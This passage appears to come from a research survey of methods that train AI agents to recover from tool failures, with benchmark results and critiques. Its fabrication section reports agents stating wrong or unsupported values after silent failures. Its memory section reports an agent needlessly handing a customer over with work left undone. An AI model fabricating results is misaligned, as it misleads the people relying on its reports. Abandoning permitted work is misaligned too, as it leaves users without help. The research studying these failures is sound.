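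This gain cannot come from undoing harm caused by clean training, because the untrained model scored only 16.2%, below the clean-trained one. However, the skills involved are closely related. An agent that has to choose between two tools with the same name learns to look beyond the name, which it must also do to find the cheaper of two tools. A timeout requires a different response, so transfer to runtime errors would be more impressive if it held up against a clean-trained model with the same schedule. Zhou and colleagues do not report how these two additional models handled runtime errors, which could have shown whether any one group of perturbations is responsible for that transfer.

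### Longer tasks and repeated errors

All these results come from one model with three billion parameters, on tasks that need a single correct call. The error always occurs on the first call, and the agent has one turn to respond. The confidence intervals account for the limited number of test tasks but not for variation between training runs.

The error also disappears after one call. When Zhou and colleagues made a timeout recur up to three times, the clean-trained model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They did not run this test on ToolRL-DR, so it is unknown whether its greater persistence lasts beyond one retry.

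Longer tasks give an agent more chances to recover, but also more chances to accumulate errors. The large runtime drops in AgentRobustBench may not apply to strong agents on longer tasks. On Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard for airline customer service tasks, the eight highest-ranked agents scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for maintaining accuracy when faults occur. However, the leaderboard ranks agents by robustness, so these eight are its most resilient, and its faults may be milder than those in AgentRobustBench.

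## Agent-Reflex and Bench2Robust, training on realistic tool failures

ToolRL-DR left runtime errors out of training. Two other projects from 2026 train agents on such errors and try to make them realistic. *Agent-Reflex* takes its errors from logs of agents at work. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates failures and controls whether the agent can still complete the task by retrying or changing tools. Both methods made agents more successful when tools failed, without visibly hurting their performance on clean tasks. Bench2Robust's gains were much smaller when a tool returned a wrong result without an error message.

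### Failures mined from logs

Agent-Reflex trains agents in simulated services modelled on 557 widely used MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. For each server specification, one agent builds a database and another writes working tools. Each service has 60 tasks whose results a program can check.

Agent-Reflex ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool returns, of which 24,510 (13.8%) were errors. A language model sorted the errors into eight families by their wording.

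| Family | Share of errors (%) | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable | 33.6 | Retry a limited number of times, then switch |
| Authentication or permission | 17.9 | Renew the credentials or ask for access |
| Timeout | 14.7 | Check whether anything changed, then retry |
| Missing resource | 10.5 | Check the identifier or search for the right one |
| Invalid argument | 10.2 | Correct the call |
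| Other execution error | 8.3 | Read the output and choose a specific remedy |
| Rate limit | 4.5 | Wait or combine requests |
| Network connection | 0.3 | Treat as temporary unless it recurs |

These errors are more realistic than ones researchers invent, but they come from benchmarks, not from agents serving customers. Searching for error messages also misses failures that don't produce one. If a flight search returned last week's prices, it would be among the 153,190 returns counted as successful.

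To prepare the training data, the team replaced each tool return with an error with a probability of 20%. They drew the eight error families equally often so that rare ones appeared often enough to learn from. Network errors therefore make up about 12.5% of injected errors, some 40 times their share in the log. But the four families for which waiting or retrying can work have a similar combined share in both, at 53% of logged errors and about half of injected ones.

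### Reflective skills and three training stages

In the first stage, nine models with 4 to 284 billion parameters attempt the tasks with injected errors. Another model compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and writes short recovery rules, called reflection skills. This produced 1,170 skills, or about two per service. One skill for a hotel booking service is to reread the booking record and treat a payment link as the start of a booking, not as proof of payment.

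The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on 54,000 trajectories. GPT-5 wrote PALADIN's recoveries, but here Qwen3-8B, the model in training, writes its own. It produces corrections in three ways:

- It resumes a failed attempt just before the first mistake, with the relevant skill in view.
- It restarts the whole task with the skill in view.
- It continues after a simulated user corrects it. Some of these users give bad advice, so that the model does not learn to obey every correction.

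The team keeps only attempts that pass an automatic check and removes the skill from the stored text. Suppose the booking agent gave up after its search for flights to Oslo timed out. It would resume just after the timeout, read the skill and search again. The training example would contain the timeout and the new search but not the skill, so the model would learn to retry without being told.

The third stage is reinforcement learning with eight attempts per task, two of them with injected errors. Unlike NoisyAgent, Agent-Reflex scores clean and noisy attempts against one shared average. It also computes how likely the model was to write each token with and without the skill in view:

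Δ = log p(token, with the skill) − log p(token, without it)

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

The weight w is what the token receives in an additional training signal, and β controls how strongly that weight depends on the skill. If the skill doubles a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, Δ is 0.69 and, with β = 1, the weight is 0.67. If the skill halves the probability, the weight is 0.33. Training therefore favours steps that agree with the skill, and the finished agent works without the skill library.

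### How Agent-Reflex performed

On five ordinary tool-use benchmarks, Agent-Reflex raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 40.2 to 58.6. The table shows its AgentNoiseBench results in per cent. EnvScaler, the comparison method, trains the same model in simulated services without added errors.

| Test | Untrained | EnvScaler | Agent-Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, clean | 26.2 | 37.9 | 62.1 |
| τ²-Bench, tool noise | 14.1 | 20.8 | 38.4 |
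| τ²-Bench, user noise | 26.2 | 33.4 | 53.4 |
| VitaBench, clean | 11.4 | 15.8 | 17.5 |
| VitaBench, tool noise | 3.3 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| VitaBench, user noise | 5.5 | 13.6 | 15.2 |

Much of the gain under noise reflects greater general ability, since clean scores rose too. But with tool noise, Agent-Reflex also kept a larger share of its clean score than EnvScaler did: 62% versus 55% on τ²-Bench, and 54% versus 32% on VitaBench. With user noise, the two methods kept similar shares. These percentages are rough because the noisy tests use a stricter rule, which counts a success only if the noise never led the agent off course.

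It is unclear how much the realistic errors contributed, because the team reports no figures for a version trained without injected errors or with the same number of invented ones. Removing the examples in which the model corrects its own mistakes lowered the average noisy score on τ²-Bench from 45.9% to 41.3%. The team says that changing the share of noisy attempts in reinforcement learning made little difference, but gives no numbers.

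### Failures and blocked tools in Bench2Robust

Bench2Robust simulates nine failures. Six produce an error message and together affect 26% of calls: timeouts (6%), rate limits and server errors (5% each), malformed responses (4%), and rejected credentials and changed data formats (3% each). The other three silently corrupt the data and affect another 14%: missing data (5%), outdated values (4%) and wrong values (5%). The remaining 60% of calls are clean. An attempt can contain at most five of these random failures, with at most two in a row on the same tool.

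Random failures alone make it hard to judge an agent's decisions, because an agent that retries blindly looks robust if the fault happens to disappear, and a sensible agent can fail if the fault persists. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues therefore also block some tools for a whole attempt. This creates three possible situations in the Lisbon booking: the search tool works after a retry, it stays down but another search tool works, or every search tool stays down and the agent should stop and tell the user.

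The team trained Qwen3-4B, and in a second experiment Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning on 937 retail tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each task, eight of them clean. Training began with failures that a retry could solve and later added blocked tools. In the final phase, a quarter of the tasks were impossible. The reward is

R = efficiency × repetition, if the agent completes the task

R = 0.3 × share of required actions completed × repetition, if it does not

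Efficiency starts at 1 and drops by 0.02 for each turn after the twelfth, to a minimum of 0.3. Repetition is also normally 1, but three identical calls reduce it to 0.5 and four reduce it to 0. A success in 20 turns without repeated calls therefore earns 0.84.

The reward gives no credit for correctly stopping when a task is impossible. The tests leave out impossible tasks because the original benchmarks cannot score stopping as a success, so they don't show whether the agent learned when to give up.

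During training, the model also reads a text called Bayesian Tool Memory. It lists alternative tools, recovery rules and, for each tool and error, an estimate of how often an attempt succeeds after that error. The estimate is α / (α + β), where α rises with each success and β with each failure. After training, the agent can work with or without this memory.

### What training and memory each added

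The table shows Qwen3-4B's success rates, in per cent, on 402 held-out retail tasks. The last column shows results with alternative tools added to the standard set.

| Agent | Clean | With failures | With failures and extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Memory only | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Training only | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Training and memory | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

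With the standard tools, memory helped more than twice as much as training. This memory kept updating from the outcomes of earlier test tasks, but a deployed agent may not find out as reliably whether it succeeded. In a separate comparison that included the training tasks, memory raised the untrained model's success rate from 23.2% to 37.8% without updates and to 41.6% with them.

Practice under heavy disturbance also helped under lighter disturbance, though the benefit was smaller. Training and memory together raised success from 49.0% to 61.4% when 10% of calls failed, and from 53.2% to 62.2% when 5% failed.

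The trained skill transferred only weakly to other domains. Without memory, the success rate under tool failures rose from 30.7% to 33.4% on airline tasks, from 13.5% to 15.0% on 200 function-calling tasks (a gain of three tasks), and from 19.3% to 20.2% on 114 telecom tasks (a gain of one task). Training covered all nine failures, so these tests don't measure transfer to a new kind of failure.

### Injection rates and observed rates

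Errors made up about 14% of Agent-Reflex's logged returns, while Bench2Robust disturbs 40% of unblocked calls. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues describe the 40% rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates.

The difference is smaller on a fair comparison. The log counts only visible errors, which affect 26% of calls in Bench2Robust. Half of its training attempts are clean, so the average across all training is about 13%, before counting blocked tools and the limit on random failures. Agent-Reflex injects errors into only a quarter of its reinforcement learning attempts. If it uses the same 20% rate there, it disturbs about 5% of tool returns overall, in addition to errors the agent causes itself.

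A realistic failure rate depends on the tool and the model. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking work, recorded errors in 11.0% of terminal commands but only 0.3% of file operations. Across models, error rates ranged from 2.3% of calls for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The mix of failures matters as well as their number. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) classified 57,240 discussion threads from open-source MCP projects. Of the failures it used, 71.2% produced an explicit error, 19.1% produced wrong or unusable content without an error, and the rest were delays or missing responses. About 91% lasted until someone fixed them. Developers are more likely to report lasting faults, so the 91% figure overstates how common they are, but it still supports Bench2Robust's decision to keep some tools blocked.

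### Needless retries and distrust of sound tools

An agent that practises with too many failures might learn to repeat calls unnecessarily. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes actions that take effect even though the agent gets an error. If a flight booking goes through but the confirmation times out, a retry may buy a second ticket. The paper proposes checking for an existing booking before trying again.

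In Bench2Robust, a call that returns a visible error never takes effect, so a retry is always safe, and the memory text tells the agent to retry at least once. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues warn that their training could encourage excessive retries, but they do not count needless ones. Their step counts offer some reassurance, since the agent with memory averaged 12.2 steps on clean tasks before training and 12.3 after it. Agent-Reflex's advice on timeouts is safer because it includes checking whether anything changed, but its team does not count needless retries either.

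The agent might also learn to distrust sound results. Neither project measures this directly, and clean success rates show it only when the distrust makes the agent fail. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured it more directly, as the share of trials in which an agent reported a problem although the tool call had succeeded. That share was 26.8% for six models without special training. Comparing the share before and after training would show whether exposure to failures makes agents more suspicious.

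The risk has some experimental support. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, fine-tuned three models on examples that included successfully resisting false search results. When search results were correct, accuracy then fell by 2.1 points for Qwen3-30B, 8.9 for GPT-OSS-20B and 3.6 for Gemma-4-31B. Two of the three models also adopted false results more often than before. Fine-tuning on correct results alone lowered accuracy too, so distrust may not be the only cause.

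### Fabrication after silent failures

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, November 2026) examines what agents report after a tool fails. Its test environment, RetryRealistic, has real files with enforced permissions, working databases, a command line and a local web server with prepared data. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer and an alternative way to reach it. The operating system or the web server produces some of the nine faults, such as denied permissions, and the test program injects the others.

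The team ran four agents 2,100 times with faults and sorted the final answers into three groups. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. The figures are percentages of runs.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
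| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |
| All four | 17.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 |

How often agents fabricated answers depended heavily on the type of fault. They did so in 38.3% of runs with partial results, but in only 15.3% of runs with denied permissions, where 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure. In one case, a tool returned half of a sales file and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. "Fabrication" is a strong word for this, since the agent correctly added up the rows it received but mistakenly treated them as complete.

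Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content itself was responsible by changing only what the tool returned at the point of failure. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. An instruction never to invent data lowered fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it did not help with partial results, where an agent that has not noticed the missing rows has no reason to think it is inventing anything.

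### Why practice with visible errors may not be enough

Practice with timeouts can teach an agent to try again after an error message. A silent failure produces no message, so the agent has to find the problem by comparing the result with the request, an earlier result or another source. Kraishan found that agents treated 91.3% of visible errors as a problem but only 58.8% of silent corruptions. Asking two of the models to check every result did not improve detection.

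Bench2Robust's results show a similar divide between visible and silent failures. Averaged over the types of failure, a memory containing advice about tools and errors raised the untrained model's success rate by 18.9 points for visible errors but by only 2.2 points for silent ones. For wrong values, it lowered success from 33.8% to 29.2%. Training, which included practice on silent failures, added about 7 points for both groups.

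Even that practice may not prepare an agent for every silent failure. In Bench2Robust, a repeated call often returns the correct value, so the agent can spot an error by comparing the two results. In RetryRealistic, a shortened file comes back shortened every time, so the agent has to find other evidence of the error.

Agent-Reflex offers some evidence that training on one type of failure can help with another. All eight of its error families are visible, so none consists of wrong results that look correct. Yet its agent handled misleading and incomplete tool results better than both the untrained model and EnvScaler. Agent-Reflex credits the injected failures and the skills drawn from them. Since the injected failures included no wrong results that look correct, the skills are a more likely cause, and several are instructions to check the data the agent receives. For example, one for a market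 data service is to compare every returned row with the requested company and dates.

Agents also sometimes notice a problem but fail to act on it. Yang and colleagues gave agents false results from a calculation tool. Two Qwen reasoning models had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the cases where they used a false number in their answer. Training would therefore have to teach agents both to notice conflicts and to act on them.

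Agents cannot detect some silent failures from the tool's response. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied such cases in 15 real online services, where the response was well formed and consistent but did not answer the request. Even when warned about the result, agents gave a wrong answer in 70.1% of cases. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, and withholding the suspect value reduced it to 1.7%. Neither measure recovers the missing information.

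## SENTINEL, easier variants of tasks the agent cannot solve

The methods described so far add failures to tasks that an agent can already solve at least some of the time. Tasks that the agent never solves give reinforcement learning no successful attempts to reinforce. *SENTINEL* creates easier variants of these tasks and also builds new tasks from the agent's recurring mistakes. Its agents did better than agents trained only on the original tasks, but nearly all of the measured gain came from the tasks built from mistakes.

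### Why a task can be too hard to learn from

In GRPO, a group in which every attempt fails has only zero advantages and so provides no signal. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^8

If the agent succeeds on 1% of attempts, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%. The agent then needs about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one that contains a success. At a success rate of 30%, about 94% of groups contain one. An easier version of the task can therefore provide about twelve times as many useful groups for the same number of attempts, although this only helps if what the agent learns carries over to the original task.

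The same arithmetic applies to tasks that have become too easy. If the agent succeeds 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain a failure, and the other 92% provide no signal.

SENTINEL's reward reduces the problem slightly. A success earns 1 point, and a failed attempt earns up to 0.3 points, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took. Rewards can therefore differ within a group of failures, but only by a small amount. SENTINEL also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would make these small differences count as much as the difference between success and failure.

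### How SENTINEL creates new tasks

The first version of SENTINEL, from June 2026, built new tasks from the agent's recurring mistakes. A revised version from December 2026 also adjusts the difficulty of these tasks based on how the agent has done so far.

| Agent's results on a task | What SENTINEL creates |
|---|---|
| Every attempt in the latest group succeeded | A harder variant |
| Some attempts succeeded | A new task that invites the same mistake |
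| No attempt succeeded in two full groups | An easier variant |

It also creates a few tasks about situations that training has not yet covered.

In one common failure in the banking tasks, a customer miscalculates the cash back on a card and insists on the wrong sum, and the agent gives in and files a dispute. If the agent sometimes resists, SENTINEL can create a task in which another customer makes a similar mistake with other purchases. If the agent always gives in, an easier variant might have only one purchase and a customer who insists mildly. If it always resists, a harder variant might add similar purchases or make the customer more stubborn.

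The language model Kimi-K3 plans an easier variant by reading a failed attempt and identifying the step that went wrong. The variant keeps this step and drops the requests and lookups that the agent already handles. The bank's rules and tools stay the same, so SENTINEL makes the task easier rather than making a tool fault milder.

If all eight first attempts at the variant fail, SENTINEL makes an even easier one. If the agent masters a variant, SENTINEL can make a harder one, moving the difficulty back towards that of the original task. Each task gets at most one easier and one harder variant, and a chain of variants can extend at most four steps from the original task.

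Kimi-K3 also judges whether an unsolved task is itself faulty, since an easier version of a broken task would be useless. The team found several tasks in the banking benchmark that a correct agent could not pass. In eight of them, the tool for closing an account saved any reason the agent gave, and the grader then marked the result wrong because the reference answer included no reason. The team fixed these faults for all the methods it compared.

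### Gains over ordinary reinforcement learning

The team tested SENTINEL on customer service tasks for a bank, a shop and an airline. All models first received supervised fine-tuning. The GRPO baseline then trained only on the original tasks, while SENTINEL also used its generated ones. The table shows success rates on held-out tasks, in per cent.

| Tasks | Model | After fine-tuning | GRPO | SENTINEL |
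|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Qwen3.5 27B | 48.3 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Banking | Qwen3.5 9B | 39.2 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| Retail | Qwen3-4B | 75.8 | 85.0 | 88.3 |
| Airline | Qwen3-4B | 68.8 | 76.2 | 81.2 |

The larger banking model also did better than Kimi-K3, which scored 53.3% even though it had built the training tasks. Kimi-K3 has the relevant rules when it builds a task, but an agent has to find them during the conversation.

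SENTINEL's lead over GRPO is between 2.5 and 5.0 points, but the tests are small. The five-point lead in banking with the larger model amounts to six more successes in 120 attempts, and the lead in airline to four more in 80. The team also reported each model's best checkpoint on the test tasks, which inflates both methods' scores. SENTINEL was ahead in all four comparisons, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

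### What the easier variants contributed

The team trained several other versions of the larger banking model to find out which generated tasks mattered.

| Tasks added to the original ones | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.8 |
| New, easier and harder tasks built without analysing failures | 55.8 |
| Tasks built once, before training | 56.7 |
| All tasks from an earlier SENTINEL run, available from the start | 56.7 |
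| Only tasks built from mistakes on partly solved tasks | 60.0 |
| All of SENTINEL's tasks | 60.8 |

Tasks built from mistakes account for 4.2 points of the 5.0-point gain. Easier variants, harder variants and tasks about new situations together added 0.8 points, or one more success in 120 attempts. The team did not train a version with easier variants alone, so their separate effect is unknown, but probably small here. The tasks built from mistakes are about as difficult as the tasks they came from, so SENTINEL is good evidence for practising specific mistakes but weak evidence for practising easier variants.

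The effect was small partly because many easier variants were still too hard. The agent failed all eight first attempts on six of the 14 variants it trained on. Eight of the 14 produced at least one group of attempts with both successes and failures, compared with 28 of the 36 tasks built from mistakes.

SENTINEL also barely reduced the share of groups in which every attempt failed. In banking, this share was 22.2% with GRPO and 21.5% with SENTINEL, and in airline it was 11.8% and 11.0%. The share of airline groups in which every attempt succeeded changed more, falling from 45.3% with GRPO to 32.3% with SENTINEL. SENTINEL thus mainly replaced tasks that had become too easy.

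The easier variants reduced wasted practice somewhat but made little difference to the final score. When the team kept only the tasks built from mistakes, every attempt failed in 32.2% of groups on generated tasks, compared with 24.9% for the full method.

SENTINEL's advantage over GRPO disappeared when Kimi-K3 received only a general instruction to write a similar, easier or harder task, without seeing how the agent had failed. Timing also mattered, because tasks built before training stopped matching the agent's weaknesses as it improved.

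### Whether the same mistakes became rarer

*SENTINEL* reports only overall success rates on held-out tasks, not how often the agent gave in to a mistaken customer on them before and after training. The higher scores could therefore reflect fewer of the targeted mistakes or a more general improvement.

The training results are only suggestive. On generated tasks that the agent practised at least twice, its success rate rose by 21 points in retail (to 70%) and airline (to 78%), but by only 5 points in banking (to 43%). Because these figures cover only practised tasks, they don't measure transfer to new ones.

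One example shows why counting the mistakes would be useful. A customer asked the agent to check the cash machine fees on three accounts, which contained nine errors. The agent succeeded in one of eight attempts and usually overlooked one error. SENTINEL built a similar task about another customer, and in the next two groups of eight attempts at the original task, the agent succeeded five times and then four. Success later fell to two of eight, after the analysis had found a different mistake, miscounting the free withdrawals on one account. The first mistake may have become rarer even though the success rate ended up close to where it started.

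The tests show that SENTINEL's training improves an agent's performance on ordinary tasks. They don't measure how the agent handles broken tools or malicious inputs, because the tools worked normally.

### Practising similar failures again

*Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) selects practice tasks from existing ones instead of writing new ones. After a failed attempt, the model being trained identifies the failure pattern, searches a record of earlier failures for tasks with the same pattern, and adds them to the training set at full difficulty. In one household task, for example, the model took the wrong apple from a fridge. It classed this as confusing two objects and retrieved other tasks with the same mistake.

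Role-Agent's main baseline is GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same situation. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, Role-Agent raised success from 86.7% to 90.9% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and from 65.0% to 71.9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Not all of the gain comes from retrieval, because Role-Agent also rewards the model for correctly predicting the results of its actions. Without retrieval, the scores were 87.5% and 66.9%, so retrieval added 3.4 and 5.0 points.

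This comparison removes the extra practice entirely. A fairer test of the failure patterns would retrieve the same number of failed tasks at random. Retrieval also can't solve the zero-signal problem alone, because repeating a task the agent never solves still provides no signal. Retrieval helps if the agent can sometimes solve another task with the same pattern.

The retrieved tasks contain no hints, so no help needs to be removed before testing. Wang and colleagues report counts of failure patterns for training but not for the test tasks. During training, the record grew from 996 failures at step 15 to 3,931 at step 150.

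### Procedural hints during retries

A failed task can also provide training data if a model gets help while retrying it. *FAILFORGE* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train programming agents by supervised fine-tuning. A teacher model, Kimi-K2.6, attempted 2,401 programming tasks five times each and failed every attempt on 832 of them. Ordinary fine-tuning on successful attempts would discard these tasks.

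For each one, the teacher studied its failed attempts, the test results and the correct solution, then wrote a short procedure for investigating that kind of problem. A procedure might recommend checking every place that uses a renamed variable, but should not reveal where the bug is. A second model, GPT-5.4, rejected procedures that would let a reader reconstruct the solution. The teacher then made five more attempts with access to the procedure.

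The team compared this with five more attempts without help and five attempts with a hint about the specific task. They added the first success on each task to the training data of a smaller student model, Qwen3.5-4B, then tested the student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Help during the extra attempts | Failed tasks solved by the teacher | Student's success rate (%) |
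|---|---|---|
| No extra attempts | – | 59.6 |
| None | 119 | 63.0 |
| Specific hint | 352 | 63.8 |
| General procedure | 218 | 66.2 |

The teacher solved fewer tasks with general procedures than with specific hints, but the procedures produced a better student. A hint can lead the teacher straight to the bug, so the recorded attempt may contain little of the search that the student needs to learn. When Lv and colleagues gave the teacher guidance written for another task in the same software project, procedures kept 59.3% of their benefit, compared with 20.8% for hints.

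The fairest baseline is extra attempts without help. SENTINEL beat it by 3.2 points for the smaller student but only 0.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B. On problems in several programming languages, the two methods had the same first-attempt success rate for both students.

The team removed the procedures from the recorded attempts before training, and the student did not have them during testing. Leaving the procedures in the training data lowered the smaller student's score from 66.2% to 64.6%, probably because it learned to rely on them.

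FailForge comes closer than SENTINEL to measuring a specific mistake on held-out tasks. Many of the procedures concern where to make a fix, and Lv and colleagues measured the share of a student's edited files that were the right ones. In failed attempts, this share rose from 33% without the extra training examples to 45% with them. However, extra attempts without help already raised it to 42%, so the procedures contributed only a small part of the improvement.

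### More informative environments

Environment Tuning helps the agent by giving it clearer error messages. In *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 400 tasks from BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, and tested them on 400 others. If an agent searches for a flight with an invalid airport code, the original tool returns only "No available route". The modified tool reports that the code is invalid, which suggests looking up the right one first. The agent still has to find the correct code and complete the booking.

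The method also gives partial credit. Each task contains several user requests, and the reward is the share the agent handles correctly. If one attempt completes one of four requests and another completes two, they earn 0.25 and 0.5, and this difference gives GRPO a training signal even though both attempts fail the task. With a reward only for complete success, training made almost no progress on tasks with missing tools or missing information.

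Training has four stages. The agent first learns to write valid tool calls, then practises basic tasks with the clearer error messages and partial credit. The third stage adds harder tasks, and the fourth restores the original error messages, which the tests also use.

Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 7.0% to 36.9%, compared with 17.4% after training directly with GRPO. It scored 32.0% after the third stage and gained another 4.9 points in the fourth, which is good evidence that the model did not depend on the clearer messages. The messages alone do not explain the 19.5-point difference from the GRPO baseline, because the curriculum and partial credit also differed and direct training was unstable. In a separate comparison, Lu and colleagues found that the messages improved performance by more than 20% on tasks with missing tools or information.

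Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 1% to 15% on web search tasks, while that of ToolACE-2, a version of Llama already trained to use tools, fell from 22.8% to 19.6% on memory tasks. These tests measure whether the training transfers to new kinds of task, but not whether it transfers to a specific kind of failure absent from training.

*Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) tested helpful environments more directly by comparing the same reinforcement learning methods with and without the help. Early in training, the agent sometimes received a suggested next action, and later it received more information about the current situation. Across two models and three training methods, training with this help raised the average score in environments without it by 2.82 percentage points.

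The help lowered the smaller model's score on tasks where the user left out necessary information. The score of this model, Qwen3-4B, fell with all three training methods, in one case from 41% to 34%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the agent had become too ready to follow cues when it should have asked a question. The larger model's score, that of Qwen3-8B, did not fall.

Training became unstable when attempts in the same GRPO group received different help, perhaps because an attempt could then score above the group's average by getting better help rather than making better decisions. On AppWorld, a benchmark of long tasks across several apps, neither model earned any reward even with help, so training had no successes to learn from.

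## Learning from past failures through memory without retraining

An agent can also learn from failures without training, by writing down lessons from earlier tasks and reading them during later ones. These lessons sometimes help when the agent retries a task it failed. They help less reliably on new tasks, especially when the agent has only failures to learn from.

### How an agent carries lessons between tasks

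After a task, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a lesson. The harness stores the lesson and adds it to the agent's input in a later task. If the Lisbon booking failed because the agent stopped after a timeout, the lesson might be to try a second search tool. When another user asks for a hotel in Bergen, the harness can place that lesson in front of the request.

Three recent systems store lessons in different forms:

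- ReasoningBank keeps a growing collection of short notes and retrieves the ones most relevant to each new task.
- SkillOpt maintains a single document of instructions, called a skill. It tries out each proposed edit on a separate set of tasks and keeps the edit only if the score improves.
- Evo-Harness keeps rules in the harness, some general and some for a particular kind of task or tool, and supplies the relevant ones before each task.

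Memory systems also differ in what they learn from. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes Agent Workflow Memory as learning from successful attempts, Reflexion from failed ones, and ReasoningBank and SkillOpt from both. Developers can also add memories of events that never happened, such as attacks the agent refused. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) instead trains small additions to the model to store lessons from failures.

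### Learning from failures alone

In October 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested what these three systems can learn when every lesson comes from a failure. The agent starts with an empty memory and works through a series of tasks. After task t, its memory S changes as follows:

S_t = S_{t−1}, if the attempt succeeded

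S_t = U(S_{t−1}, attempt t), if it failed

U is the system's own procedure for turning an attempt into lessons. An occasional success therefore leaves the memory unchanged.

The team used ten models, from Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, in four environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, customer service in τ²-Bench, online shopping in WebShop, and work on four websites in WebArena. For each model, they selected only tasks it had failed in three separate attempts without memory. This left up to 200 tasks in ALFWorld and between 30 and 80 in τ²-Bench, in WebShop, and on each WebArena website.

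The study didn't weaken the tasks or the faults, and the agent rarely succeeded. The study is therefore a comparison case for pre-exposure to weakened problems, because it shows what an agent gains from problems it mostly can't overcome.

The agent also received no grades or correct answers. It could see tool error messages, but nobody told it that the attempt as a whole had failed, or that it was learning only from failures. This makes the test harder than many practical situations, where a developer can tell the agent whether it succeeded.

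### Repaired tasks and new tasks

After each change to the memory, the agent retried once each of the failed tasks that had prompted the change. At intervals, the team also froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks. Some retries succeeded (3.5% to 15.4% on the WebArena sites), but scores on held-out tasks rose little, and some fell. Zhao and colleagues call this the repair-generalization gap.

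With ReasoningBank on WebArena's Reddit site, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repaired 11.1% of its failed tasks, but its success rate on held-out tasks fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. Qwen3.5-4B's held-out success rate fell from 25.9% to 7.4%. The site had only 27 held-out tasks, so these drops amount to two and five tasks. In WebShop, GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1 to 23.8 points out of 100. Some agents improved, including Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6 to 32.2 points.

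Even the repairs may overstate what the agents learned, because some retries would have succeeded without any memory. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 51% chance of failing it three times in a row.

The gap remained when the team extended the ALFWorld series to 800 tasks for three models, again using only tasks that each model had failed three times. Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness declined further on held-out tasks, and Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt levelled off, although both still repaired some of the failed tasks. Nguyen and colleagues had also found that adding a lesson after a failure does not necessarily prevent a related failure later.

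### Errors in the notes

To find out why the lessons transferred so poorly, three annotators compared lessons with the attempts that produced them. They found four types of error, and one lesson could contain several. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across 11 combinations of model, memory system and environment.

| Error | Example | Share of memory updates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a harmful step as a success | Recommending an exhaustive search that had used up the agent's steps | 20–44 |
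| Blaming the wrong cause | Taking the filters on the wrong shop page as proof that it was the right one | 25–53 |
| Losing a condition | Turning "go back before a new search" into "always go back" | 20–35 |
| Giving harmful instructions | Advising the agent to hand over a customer after three failed explanations | 23–43 |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually, but not always, made fewer of these errors than Qwen3.5-27B in the same system. With Evo-Harness in ALFWorld, for example, it identified the wrong cause in 31.0% of updates, compared with 38.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

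The note advising the agent to hand over customers came from one failed phone support task in which several possible repairs remained untried. In a later task, a customer asked which buttons to press to turn on data roaming. The agent had decided to explain this step by step, but then cited the note and transferred the customer with six required actions left to do. In another task, the agent confused the customer by telling them to look for menu items that did not exist, then treated that confusion as a reason to give up. The agent failed both of these tasks, but Zhao and colleagues did not rerun them without the note to see whether it would have succeeded.

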